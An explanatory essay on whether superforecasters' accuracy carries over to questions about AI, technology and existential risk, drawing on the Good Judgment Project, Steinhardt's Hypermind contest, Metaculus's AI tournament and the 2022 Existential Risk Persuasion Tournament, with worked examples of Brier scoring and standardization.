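# Does superforecasting skill carry over to technology, AI and existential-risk questions?

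## What superforecasters are good at and what it would mean for the skill to carry over

Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record of putting probabilities on world events. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania. The project gave the title to the top 2% of its volunteers in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The tournament's questions covered military conflicts, changes of leader, negotiations and markets, and most had an answer within months. Researchers have since asked superforecasters about artificial intelligence, other new technologies, pandemics and human extinction. Whether their skill carries over to these subjects depends partly on what it consists of.

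### The tournament and its winners

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the office that oversees US intelligence, sponsored the tournament, and five university groups entered. There was good reason to doubt that anyone could do well, because professionals whom Tetlock had asked to predict political events up to five years ahead of 1988 often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015). In all, the tournament involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). After two seasons IARPA stopped funding every group except the one from Pennsylvania, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

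*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of those two seasons. The project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and it required volunteers to have a degree and take about two hours of tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. So the ordinary forecasters whom superforecasters later beat were already more educated and keener than the general public.

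The first season began with 2,246 participants, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to twelve conditions that differed in training, teamwork and other factors. At the end of the season, they put the five best forecasters from each condition into five elite teams of twelve. They repeated the selection every year. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) summarize the method as starting with thousands of forecasters, posing 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, also count as superforecasters people whom Good Judgment Inc. later picked for their accuracy on its public site, Good Judgment Open, though most superforecasters still come from the IARPA years.

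A typical question was whether Italy's Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The first two seasons had 199 such questions, which stayed open for between two and 418 days, with an average of 102. New ones came every two weeks, Mellers explained in an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2015), and people could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. Leader boards showed them their scores. This was a lot of feedback for long-range forecasting, but it was slow compared with most skills people practise. Mellers, Stone and colleagues list the long wait for feedback among the features of the task that usually go with poor performance.

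### Scoring a forecast

The tournament ranked people by their Brier score, which is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

Two questions from the first season will do as an example. Suppose a forecaster gave 90% to Berlusconi's departure, and 20% to a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea between September and December 2011. Berlusconi resigned that November. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Both events happened, so the score is

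((0.9 − 1)² + (0.2 − 1)²) / 2 = (0.01 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.325

Someone who wrote 50% for both would have scored 0.25 and come out ahead.

That is unfair with only two questions, because 20% was a sensible forecast. The project's best forecasters started near it because clashes of this kind had occurred in roughly one four-month period out of five. That frequency is a base rate, meaning how often an event happened in a set of past cases. The set is called the reference class, and here it is a run of four-month periods in those waters. A forecaster who uses a different reference class, such as only the months since some change in Chinese policy, gets a different base rate, and arithmetic can't settle which class is right.

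Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them occur, so a single unlikely event, such as a stabbing at sea, is not evidence of bad calibration. As a group, the project's volunteers were well calibrated, except when they said they were 100% sure in the first fifth of the time a question was open. They were right only about 70% of the time in those cases, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues attributed to a failure to update.

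The squared gap has a convenient property. A person who believes an event has probability q, and states p, can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. Honesty is therefore the best strategy. But the second term depends on the question and not on the forecaster. If 5% of the events in some set happen, a person who says 5% every time will average 0.0475. If half of them happen, a person who says 50% every time will average 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither has shown any ability to tell the events that will happen from those that won't. (Forecasting researchers call that ability resolution, and a large part of the superforecasters' edge lay there.) A score of 0.05 on one set of questions and 0.20 on another therefore tells us almost nothing about where a forecaster was more skilful. Anyone who wants to know whether a skill has carried over needs rivals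 who answered the same questions.

Readers can misread the scores in the Good Judgment papers, because these papers add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, the event happening and not happening. Their scores run from 0 to 2, and on a yes-or-no question they are exactly double the scores above.

### How well the lead held

Had the first season's winners merely been lucky, their scores would have slid back toward the average in the second. They didn't. Here are the average second-season scores that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues give for questions open at least a month, on the 0-to-2 scale, by when people made the forecast:

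| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In a question's first week, superforecasters were already about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in its last.

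The lead lasted beyond that season. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports high accuracy two years in a row over hundreds of questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, drawing on Tetlock's book about the project, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected from luck alone. It also reports that accuracy across all forecasters correlated at 0.65 from one year to the next, and that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did better than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

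These numbers rule out luck as the main explanation, but they do not isolate the effect of talent. From the second season on, superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters. They made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions on average, against 61. The table therefore combines the effect of selecting good forecasters with the effects of strong teammates and more work. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created. This matters for later studies because a superforecaster who fills in a survey once, alone, still has the talent but no longer has the team or the chance to make most of the revisions.

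### Better than whom?

On questions about technology or catastrophe, a superforecaster can have four quite different rivals:

- **The public.** People with no particular forecasting record or knowledge of the subject.
- **Domain experts.** People recruited for knowing the subject of the question, whatever their forecasting record.
- **The no-change rule.** A mechanical forecast that the latest value or state will persist.
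- **Trend extrapolation.** A mechanical forecast that the recent rate of change will continue.

Beating one comparison forecast doesn't guarantee beating another. For example, the best AI system on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems) might have scored 20% a year ago and 40% today, and forecasters might be asked what the best score will be a year from now. The no-change rule gives 40% and trend extrapolation gives 60%. The median member of the public might answer 45%, the median superforecaster 52% and the median expert 58%. If the best score turns out to be 75%, superforecasters have beaten the public and the no-change rule but lost to the experts and the trend line. If it turns out to be 42%, they have beaten the experts and the trend line but lost to the public and the no-change rule. Separating skill from a tendency to predict fast or slow change that happened to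 be right takes many questions, preferably including some where change was faster than forecast and some where it was slower.

The two mechanical rules are hard to beat. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, planned to remind their participants that people have repeatedly struggled to do better than even simple extrapolation. Superforecasters have already been compared with experts in geopolitics, where they did well against professional intelligence analysts, but those analysts were not forecasting the progress of a technology.

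It also matters whether a forecast comes from a person or a group. Studies often report a group's median forecast, and combining forecasts usually improves the score. Suppose one forecaster says 40%, another says 10%, and the event does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average of their two forecasts, 25%, scores better, at 0.0625. With squared errors, the average forecast never scores worse than the members do on average, and it gains more the more they disagree. A median usually gains in much the same way, but this isn't guaranteed. Comparing the median of forty superforecasters with individual experts would therefore favor the superforecasters, and the reverse comparison would favor the experts.

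Selection helps groups as well as individuals. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compares small crowds of elite forecasters in the tournament's fourth season with ordinary crowds about three times as large. The small crowds were more accurate, whether their members pooled probabilities in teams or traded on a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. But pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all forty superforecasters start from the same unsuitable reference class, their median forecast will reflect that error too.

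### Carrying the skill over

Forecasting skill transfers if people who are accurate on one kind of question are also accurate on another. Some transfer occurred within the tournament. Mellers, Stone and colleagues sorted the questions by region, answer format and how long they stayed open, and found that people who were accurate on one group of questions tended to be accurate on the rest. For example, people who did well on questions about Latin America generally did well on questions about the eurozone too. A single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation.

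This does not show how well superforecasters would do on questions about semiconductors or engineered viruses. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) state in *AIA Forecaster* that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others, but they offer no data. AI Impacts is more hopeful because little in the superforecasters' methods is specific to politics, though it warns that the evidence may not extend to technological progress. Karger and colleagues mention a century of experiments in which it proved hard to turn training on one subject into better performance on another. The parallel is loose, because those experiments are about teaching people, while superforecasters earn their title through selection. Transfer could also be partial. On AI questions, superforecasters could keep their whole lead over the public but have none over AI researchers.

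Questions about AI or extinction differ from questions about Berlusconi in several ways, most obviously in their horizon, which grows from an average of 102 days to years or decades. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, asks about 2030 and 2040, and the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked about even later dates. In Tetlock's earlier research, expert accuracy on political questions had declined toward chance by about five years ahead.

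Questions that resolve in 2100 provide no timely feedback, so nobody can use them to identify the top 2% of forecasters or learn from having been wrong. Karger and colleagues note that rigorous answers to the questions policymakers care about most may take decades, by which time it could be too late to act on them.

Comparable past cases are scarcer for questions about technology, AI and existential risk. Prime ministers lose office often enough for a forecaster to count past cases, but human extinction has no precedent, and few technologies make an obvious reference class for AI. The probabilities can also be tiny, often below 1%, where people's judgments are unstable and the Brier score barely separates one forecast from another. If a catastrophe does not happen, the scores of a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 0.1% differ by about 0.0001. Karger and colleagues would switch to a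 logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With this score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens takes an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

Finally, the answers to many technology questions can depend on the same underlying trend. The tournament's questions were spread across regions and subjects, so a surprise in Rome had little to do with a stabbing in the Yellow Sea. In *How much better can we get*, a set of slides from around 2016, Tetlock tied five technology questions to the single idea of an industrial revolution driven by AI. They included whether half of accounting jobs would be automated by 2020, whether driverless Uber cars would be on the streets of Las Vegas in 2017, and how the Go program AlphaGo would fare against the champion Lee Sedol. A forecaster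 who misjudges the pace of AI will tend to miss on all five in the same direction, and one who guesses it correctly by luck will look skilled on all five. A hundred such questions may therefore provide only a handful of independent tests.

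## The first contests on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on how fast AI systems would improve on four benchmarks. Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests for money, recruited the forecasters. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned a larger set of AI questions in 2019 from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In both cases experienced forecasters underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks. Neither contest picked its participants from Good Judgment's forecasters, although later accounts have called the Hypermind forecasters superforecasters.

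### The Hypermind forecasts for 2022

Nearly all the attention since has gone to two of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH is a set of free-response problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, and the best AI system scored about 7% when the benchmark came out in 2021. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, on which guessing scores 25% and specialists score about 90%. The other two benchmarks were Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognize actions in video, and a version of the image set CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the classifier. The altered CIFAR-10 measures robustness more than capability.

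Participants forecast the best score that any AI system would have on each benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave whole probability distributions, so it is possible to check their 90% credible intervals (the ranges to which they gave a 90% chance) as well as their central estimates. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with more of it reserved for the later dates. Split among 60 to 70 participants, that came to about $80 each per benchmark, as Steinhardt (2022) notes in *AI forecasting one year in*, which gives these results for the first date:

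| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, and the actual result was far higher. Their central forecasts for the later dates were 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so AI systems took ten months to reach roughly the score the forecasters had expected after almost four years. In 2021, Steinhardt had thought even those forecasts aggressive.

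The 2022 miss was so large partly because of timing. Google's model Minerva, which scored 50.3%, came out on the day of the deadline, and the best score before it was about 7%. Had Google published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecast for June 2023, also made in 2021, would still have been too low, at 21% against an actual best score of 69.6%.

Steinhardt considered several factors that might explain the crowd's errors. The prizes were small, and the best forecasters may not have entered. Hypermind's interface also capped how wide a distribution could be on some questions, which may have made the forecasters look surer than they were. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who entered the contest, put a 40% chance on the cap having pushed the MMLU result outside his interval. He thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even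 with a better interface.

Another forecast tested all three excuses at once. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the 2026 MATH score. They used different software, which had no cap. The actual score of 50.3% was at about their 75th percentile for 2026, but it came four years earlier. Better pay and free choice of distribution therefore did not prevent the surprise.

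### Were they superforecasters?

Planned Obsolescence describes the contest's forecasters as "superforecasters at Hypermind" who "massively undershot reality". Steinhardt also used "superforecaster" in his write-ups, but explained in a footnote to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he meant a generalist forecaster with a strong track record. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it is not the Good Judgment title. When Steinhardt called Lifland a superforecaster, Lifland replied that he was not a "superforecaster (TM)".

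Steinhardt's write-ups give no count of Good Judgment superforecasters among the 60 to 70 entrants. Some may well have taken part, since keen forecasters move between platforms. One commenter on the 2023 write-up entered both the Hypermind contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did. But nobody can work out the superforecasters' separate score from a crowd total. Steinhardt would probably have used Good Judgment instead of Hypermind without Open Philanthropy's funding, so the contest could easily have tested superforecasters directly.

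The distinction matters less for judging talent than it might seem. Lifland was first on the overall leaderboard of the forecasting platform INFER, where about 50 professional forecasters competed in 2021, and his Samotsvety team won its first two seasons, according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective*. Forecasters like him resemble superforecasters in skill and method, so their miss on MATH makes it more likely that superforecasters would have missed too. This is still evidence by analogy, because Good Judgment selected forecasters more strictly than Hypermind did.

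### The second round

After the first results, Steinhardt urged machine-learning researchers to publish their own forecasts, and in July 2022 he did so himself. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) describes how he and his research group made these forecasts in a one-hour exercise.

For MATH, they started from Minerva's 50.3% and listed ways to improve the model, such as more training data and a better method of choosing among its candidate answers. They estimated that these could add about 21 points in a year if a large lab tried, bringing the score to 71%. They also extended the trend in scores, which had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and at that pace would reach 85.1% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early leap, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of the old pace, which again gave 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress.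 After seeing the Metaculus community's median of 74%, he raised his own to 73%.

For MMLU, he noted that DeepMind's model Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, while Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics questions. He reasoned that a model with the strengths of both would score about 74.2% without any new ideas. Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was 72.5%, which he said seemed too low.

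These are the central forecasts for 30 June 2023 as they stood in July 2022, along with two mechanical rules for comparison:

| Forecast | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Trend at full speed | 85.1% | 89% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

(The full-speed figure for MMLU counts from the 74.2% that a combined model would have scored.)

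Steinhardt's forecasts did well. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a score at or below it, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better. He also rated Hypermind's MATH forecast above his own because it was narrower and still contained the result. The MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's distribution. The Hypermind forecasters had less excuse this time, because their questions closed a month after Steinhardt had published his forecasts and reasons.

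Overall, he ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. The two tournament groups had not forecast 2023, so he placed them provisionally by comparing their 2024 forecasts with a later Metaculus forecast. He was also a competitor in the contest, had designed it, and had the final word on any unclear MATH result. He admitted that this was "perhaps a bit sketchy". However, neither result was in dispute, and anyone can check the medians.

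The top two places are not independent successes either, because Steinhardt had moved his MATH forecast toward the Metaculus one. His reasons were good but imperfect. Most of the improvements he had listed arrived. But the one he had hoped would help most, a better way of choosing among answers, did not count toward the MATH result because the researchers who achieved it had trained on data that the rules excluded. He had also forgotten that larger models usually come with more training data.

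A year earlier he had guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd. He based this on conversations and his own surprise, not on recorded forecasts. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He later attributed the change partly to effort, since a formal forecast takes more thought than a remark in a hallway, and partly to selection, since researchers who volunteer forecasts may be better at forecasting. The second round measured how well some researchers can forecast when they try, so it doesn't show what the average one would have said.

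### Metaculus and the other measures of progress

Open Philanthropy's commission covered much more than benchmarks. Of its 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023, when Prieto (2023) analysed them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. They fell into four groups:

- scores on machine-learning benchmarks
- computing power, such as the best performance per dollar of a graphics chip
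- the number of new papers in various subfields
- economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies

Most of the questions had 25 to 100 forecasters, drawn from Metaculus's general membership, and some had horizons of more than six years.

To test for bias, Prieto found the percentile at which each result fell in the crowd's final distribution, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. If the crowd is unbiased and calibrated, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they bunch near 100, progress was faster than forecast. Over all 69 questions, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (which measures the largest gap between an observed and an expected distribution) found no significant departure from an even spread at the 5% level.

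The even spread came from errors in opposite directions. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. It had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. The 95% confidence interval for the benchmarks' average percentile did not overlap those for computing power and papers, and it overlapped the one for economics by two points. In a regression, every other group was also below benchmarks (p < 0.01).

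This makes it hard to blame the benchmark errors on general pessimism about AI, since a crowd that thought AI was overhyped should have been too low on papers and chips as well. The underestimates seem to have been specific to capability scores. Two other results are small further evidence against general pessimism. Forecasters in the Hypermind contest were too optimistic about the altered CIFAR-10 images, and a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI found weak signs that the crowd expected too much progress.

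The overestimates are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. Prieto attributed the biggest misses on computing power to a spike in graphics chip prices, which he traced to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Some of the other computing questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on when conferences are held. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but he expected forecasters to have learned from it.

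The crowd's accuracy was modest. Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which spreading probability evenly over the possible range earns zero and better forecasts earn more. The crowd averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. If the logarithm is to base 2, as in his explanation of the score, 0.701 means the crowd gave the true answer about 1.6 times the probability an even spread would have, and 2.17 means about 4.5 times. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread.

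Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, objected that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which was unusual for the site. He also pointed out that 70% sounds worse than it is, since a forecaster who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will outscore one who spreads probability evenly across the possible totals on only two throws out of three. Both points are sound, and the comparison is also weakened because the two averages come from different questions. Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell with the time between a question's closing and its answer, so the long horizons may not explain the gap.

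### How many independent tests?

Results on MATH and MMLU are weak evidence of any forecaster's skill, especially since the same kind of model drives both. If the four Hypermind questions of 2022 had been independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have had two or more results outside their 90% intervals about 5% of the time. The questions were not independent, so the true chance of this was probably higher. Prieto's p-values have the same problem, because an ordinary regression treats each question as separate evidence.

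The second round helps show whether errors were avoidable, because rivals answered the same questions at about the same time. Hypermind missed the 2023 leap on MMLU, but Steinhardt and Metaculus did not, and they had the same public information, so at least part of Hypermind's error was avoidable. Steinhardt and Metaculus did not succeed by always guessing high. Their MATH forecasts were only a few points above the result, while extending the trend at full speed overshot it by more than 15 points, and Steinhardt's MMLU forecast was a few points too low.

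Even so, the round's two results were far from independent, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a fine-tuned version of it set the MATH record. In October 2022 the best known MMLU score was 75.2%, from Google's Flan-PaLM, close to Hypermind's forecast of 72.5%. If OpenAI had held GPT-4 back until the autumn of 2023, the Hypermind forecasters might have looked much better. The contests do establish that experienced generalists missed a large jump in 2022, and that one group of them forecast far too low again a year later on a question that others got about right.

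More rounds on the same benchmarks would add little. Leading models now solve nearly all of MATH. As early as August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%, though one of the benchmark's creators argued that such tools should not count. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that many models have clustered in the high 80s on MMLU since GPT-4. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 may have seen some of the test questions in training, since it could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time. That makes the score a less certain measure of what the forecasters had misjudged about AI, though it doesn't excuse a low forecast of the score itself. By July 2022 the Metaculus medians for 2025 were already 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU, so those forecasts could be at most 12 and 7 points too low.

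## What the 2022 existential-risk tournament's resolved questions showed

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament, the XPT, from June to October 2022. It recruited superforecasters and domain experts as two distinct groups and gave both the same questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Hypermind contest, by contrast, did not separate Good Judgment superforecasters from other experienced generalists. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH in the XPT's first month, so participants could see how badly the 2021 forecasts had done before they settled on their own.

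By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters had given much lower probabilities than experts had to the AI progress that took place.

### Participants, stages and prizes

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (In a post written with the institute about the tournament's AI forecasts, Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered a single question.) About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. The others worked on different threats or on existential risk in general, so they did not count as domain experts on AI questions.

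These experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) cited figures from the full paper. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter guessed that experts willing to join such an unusual project were especially open to unorthodox ideas, which could have raised their forecasts for AI. Nobody has tested that guess, but it is a reason not to treat these experts as typical machine-learning researchers.

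According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts. The paper counts 59 questions and the institute counts 172, probably because a single question often asked for forecasts for several dates.

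For questions about 2024 and 2030, the institute promised prizes for accuracy, to be paid after those dates. This was impractical for 2100, so for years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues had discussed in their 2022 design paper. Under this method, participants also predict what the superforecasters and the experts will forecast, and those who predict best get the highest scores. The institute also offered prizes for good written arguments. Most of the resolved questions come from the earlier period, for which participants were rewarded for predicting events rather than other participants' forecasts.

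The superforecasters had teammates, as in the Good Judgment Project, but the teams seem to have worked less well. One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalled about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and feedback that usually took more than a week to arrive. This person had spent about 90 minutes on an initial forecast for one pandemic question. Another participant found comment threads inadequate for discussing disagreements and had wanted to set up calls.

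The forecasts also had to look much further ahead. Participants stopped revising on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a forecast about July 2025 was fixed almost 33 months in advance. Good Judgment's questions had stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers throughout. Because the XPT tested superforecasters on new subjects and over a longer horizon at once, either change could explain a poor result.

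Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views on long-run threats during four months of discussion. This was disappointing for a tournament about persuasion, but because the groups remained distinct, the comparison between them is easier to interpret.

### Putting 38 questions on one scale

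The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Some answers were in dollars, some in percentage points, and some were yes or no, so the raw errors could not be averaged directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the results in standard deviations relative to the median XPT participant.

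Standardizing usually works like this. Take a forecaster's score on a question, subtract the typical score on that question, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores on it are spread:

z = (score − typical score) / standard deviation

Then average z over all the questions. (With Brier scores, the sign has to be flipped for a positive z to mean better than typical.)

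Suppose an event that everyone thought unlikely does not happen. The typical forecaster said 2%, for a Brier score of 0.0004, and a rival said 1%, for a score of 0.0001. If the standard deviation on that question is 0.0003, the rival did one standard deviation better. On a question about a surprising leap in AI, where the typical score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a rival who scores 0.4 also does one standard deviation better. The average gives both results the same weight, although the first came from a forecast just one percentage point lower and the second from a real disagreement about what would happen.

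This sensibly stops a few questions from dominating the overall result. But it also means that a very large error on AI can't count for much more than slightly overestimating the chance of an event that didn't happen.

### Level with the experts, far ahead of the public

On this scale, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size separates the 50th percentile from about the 57th.

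The superforecasters did respectably, since they answered questions on several subjects and matched specialists who were scored only on their own. This suggests that much of their skill carried over, or at least made up for not knowing the subject. But a non-significant difference over 38 questions doesn't prove that the groups were equally skilled, and on many of the questions, nobody had much chance to stand out.

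The institute also had forecasts from a sample of educated members of the public. This group scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of the gap may come from effort, since tournament participants had months to work on their answers and were competing for money.

Some of it may also come from how people use small probabilities. A commenter on the institute's announcement cited a survey in which asking the public for odds instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but that tournament participants were probably less prone to it. People whose estimates depend that much on the format are likely to write 5% where a practised forecaster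 writes 0.5%. If the event doesn't happen, the difference in raw Brier scores is tiny (0.0025 versus 0.000025), but it can be large once the scores are standardized.

Superforecasters therefore still outperformed the public on these subjects. The experts had much the same lead over the public without a record of accurate forecasting, so it isn't clear that forecasting skill in particular produced the superforecasters' lead.

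### Losing to the simple rules

Individual forecasters did not beat the no-change rule or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued.

On questions about unlikely events, the no-change rule is very hard to beat. Say an event has a true probability of 3%. A rule that always answers 0% can expect a Brier score of 0.03. A forecaster who somehow knows the true probability can expect 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. So perfect knowledge improves the expected score by only 0.0009, which is the square of the probability. A forecaster who says 10%, which hardly seems reckless, can expect

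(0.10 − 0.03)² + 0.0291 = 0.034

and loses to the rule. For a government worried about bioweapons, a forecast of 0% is useless however well it scores in a quiet year.

The failure to beat the rules is therefore weaker evidence against the participants than it sounds, but it also makes the similar scores of superforecasters and experts less informative. If the best available answer to many questions was "nothing will happen" or "a little more than before", the two groups could score about the same even if one understood the subject better.

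Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. For the XPT's short-run forecasts, these results support using the group's median rather than any one superforecaster's answer, and checking the trend line as well.

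The rules had a good overall record, but not because of how the no-change rule performed on AI benchmarks. On MATH, that rule would have predicted a score of 50.3%, while the best score by 1 January 2025 was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). Extrapolating the trend would have come much closer. At the 2.9 points a month that Steinhardt calculated in July 2022, the score would have reached its ceiling of 100% in late 2023.

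### Four questions about AI

AI systems did better than both groups expected on MATH, MMLU and a third benchmark called QuALITY, and they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than both groups expected. The experts were closer every time. These are the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
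|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: a score as high as the one achieved | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU: a score as high as the one achieved | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY: a score as high as the one achieved | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad: gold as early as July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

The figures in the first three rows are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, because the chance of hitting any exact benchmark score is close to zero. On MATH, superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance of a score that high or higher.

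GPT-4 set a record score on MMLU less than five months after the forecasts closed, making them out of date. Experts and superforecasters differed more on MMLU than on any other benchmark, with experts giving the result about three and a half times the probability that superforecasters did.

QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The experts' forecast was about right. They gave a 43.5% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, so the result was only slightly above the middle of their forecast. It was near the top fifth of the superforecasters' forecast.

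The Olympiad is an annual competition for the world's best high-school mathematicians, who must write full proofs. XPT participants forecast the year in which an AI system would win gold. That happened in July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of the 42 points, according to the announcement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. Superforecasters and experts had both thought a win that soon very unlikely, though the experts gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

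The participants discussed plenty of arguments for fast progress. Hadshar lists the points teams raised about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Some members argued that recent progress had been impressive and faster than predicted, and that scaling laws (regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power) might continue to hold. Others answered that the scaling laws might fail, so that AI would need new breakthroughs, and that past forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. All of these points were reasonable in 2022, and the forecasts depended on how much weight people gave them.

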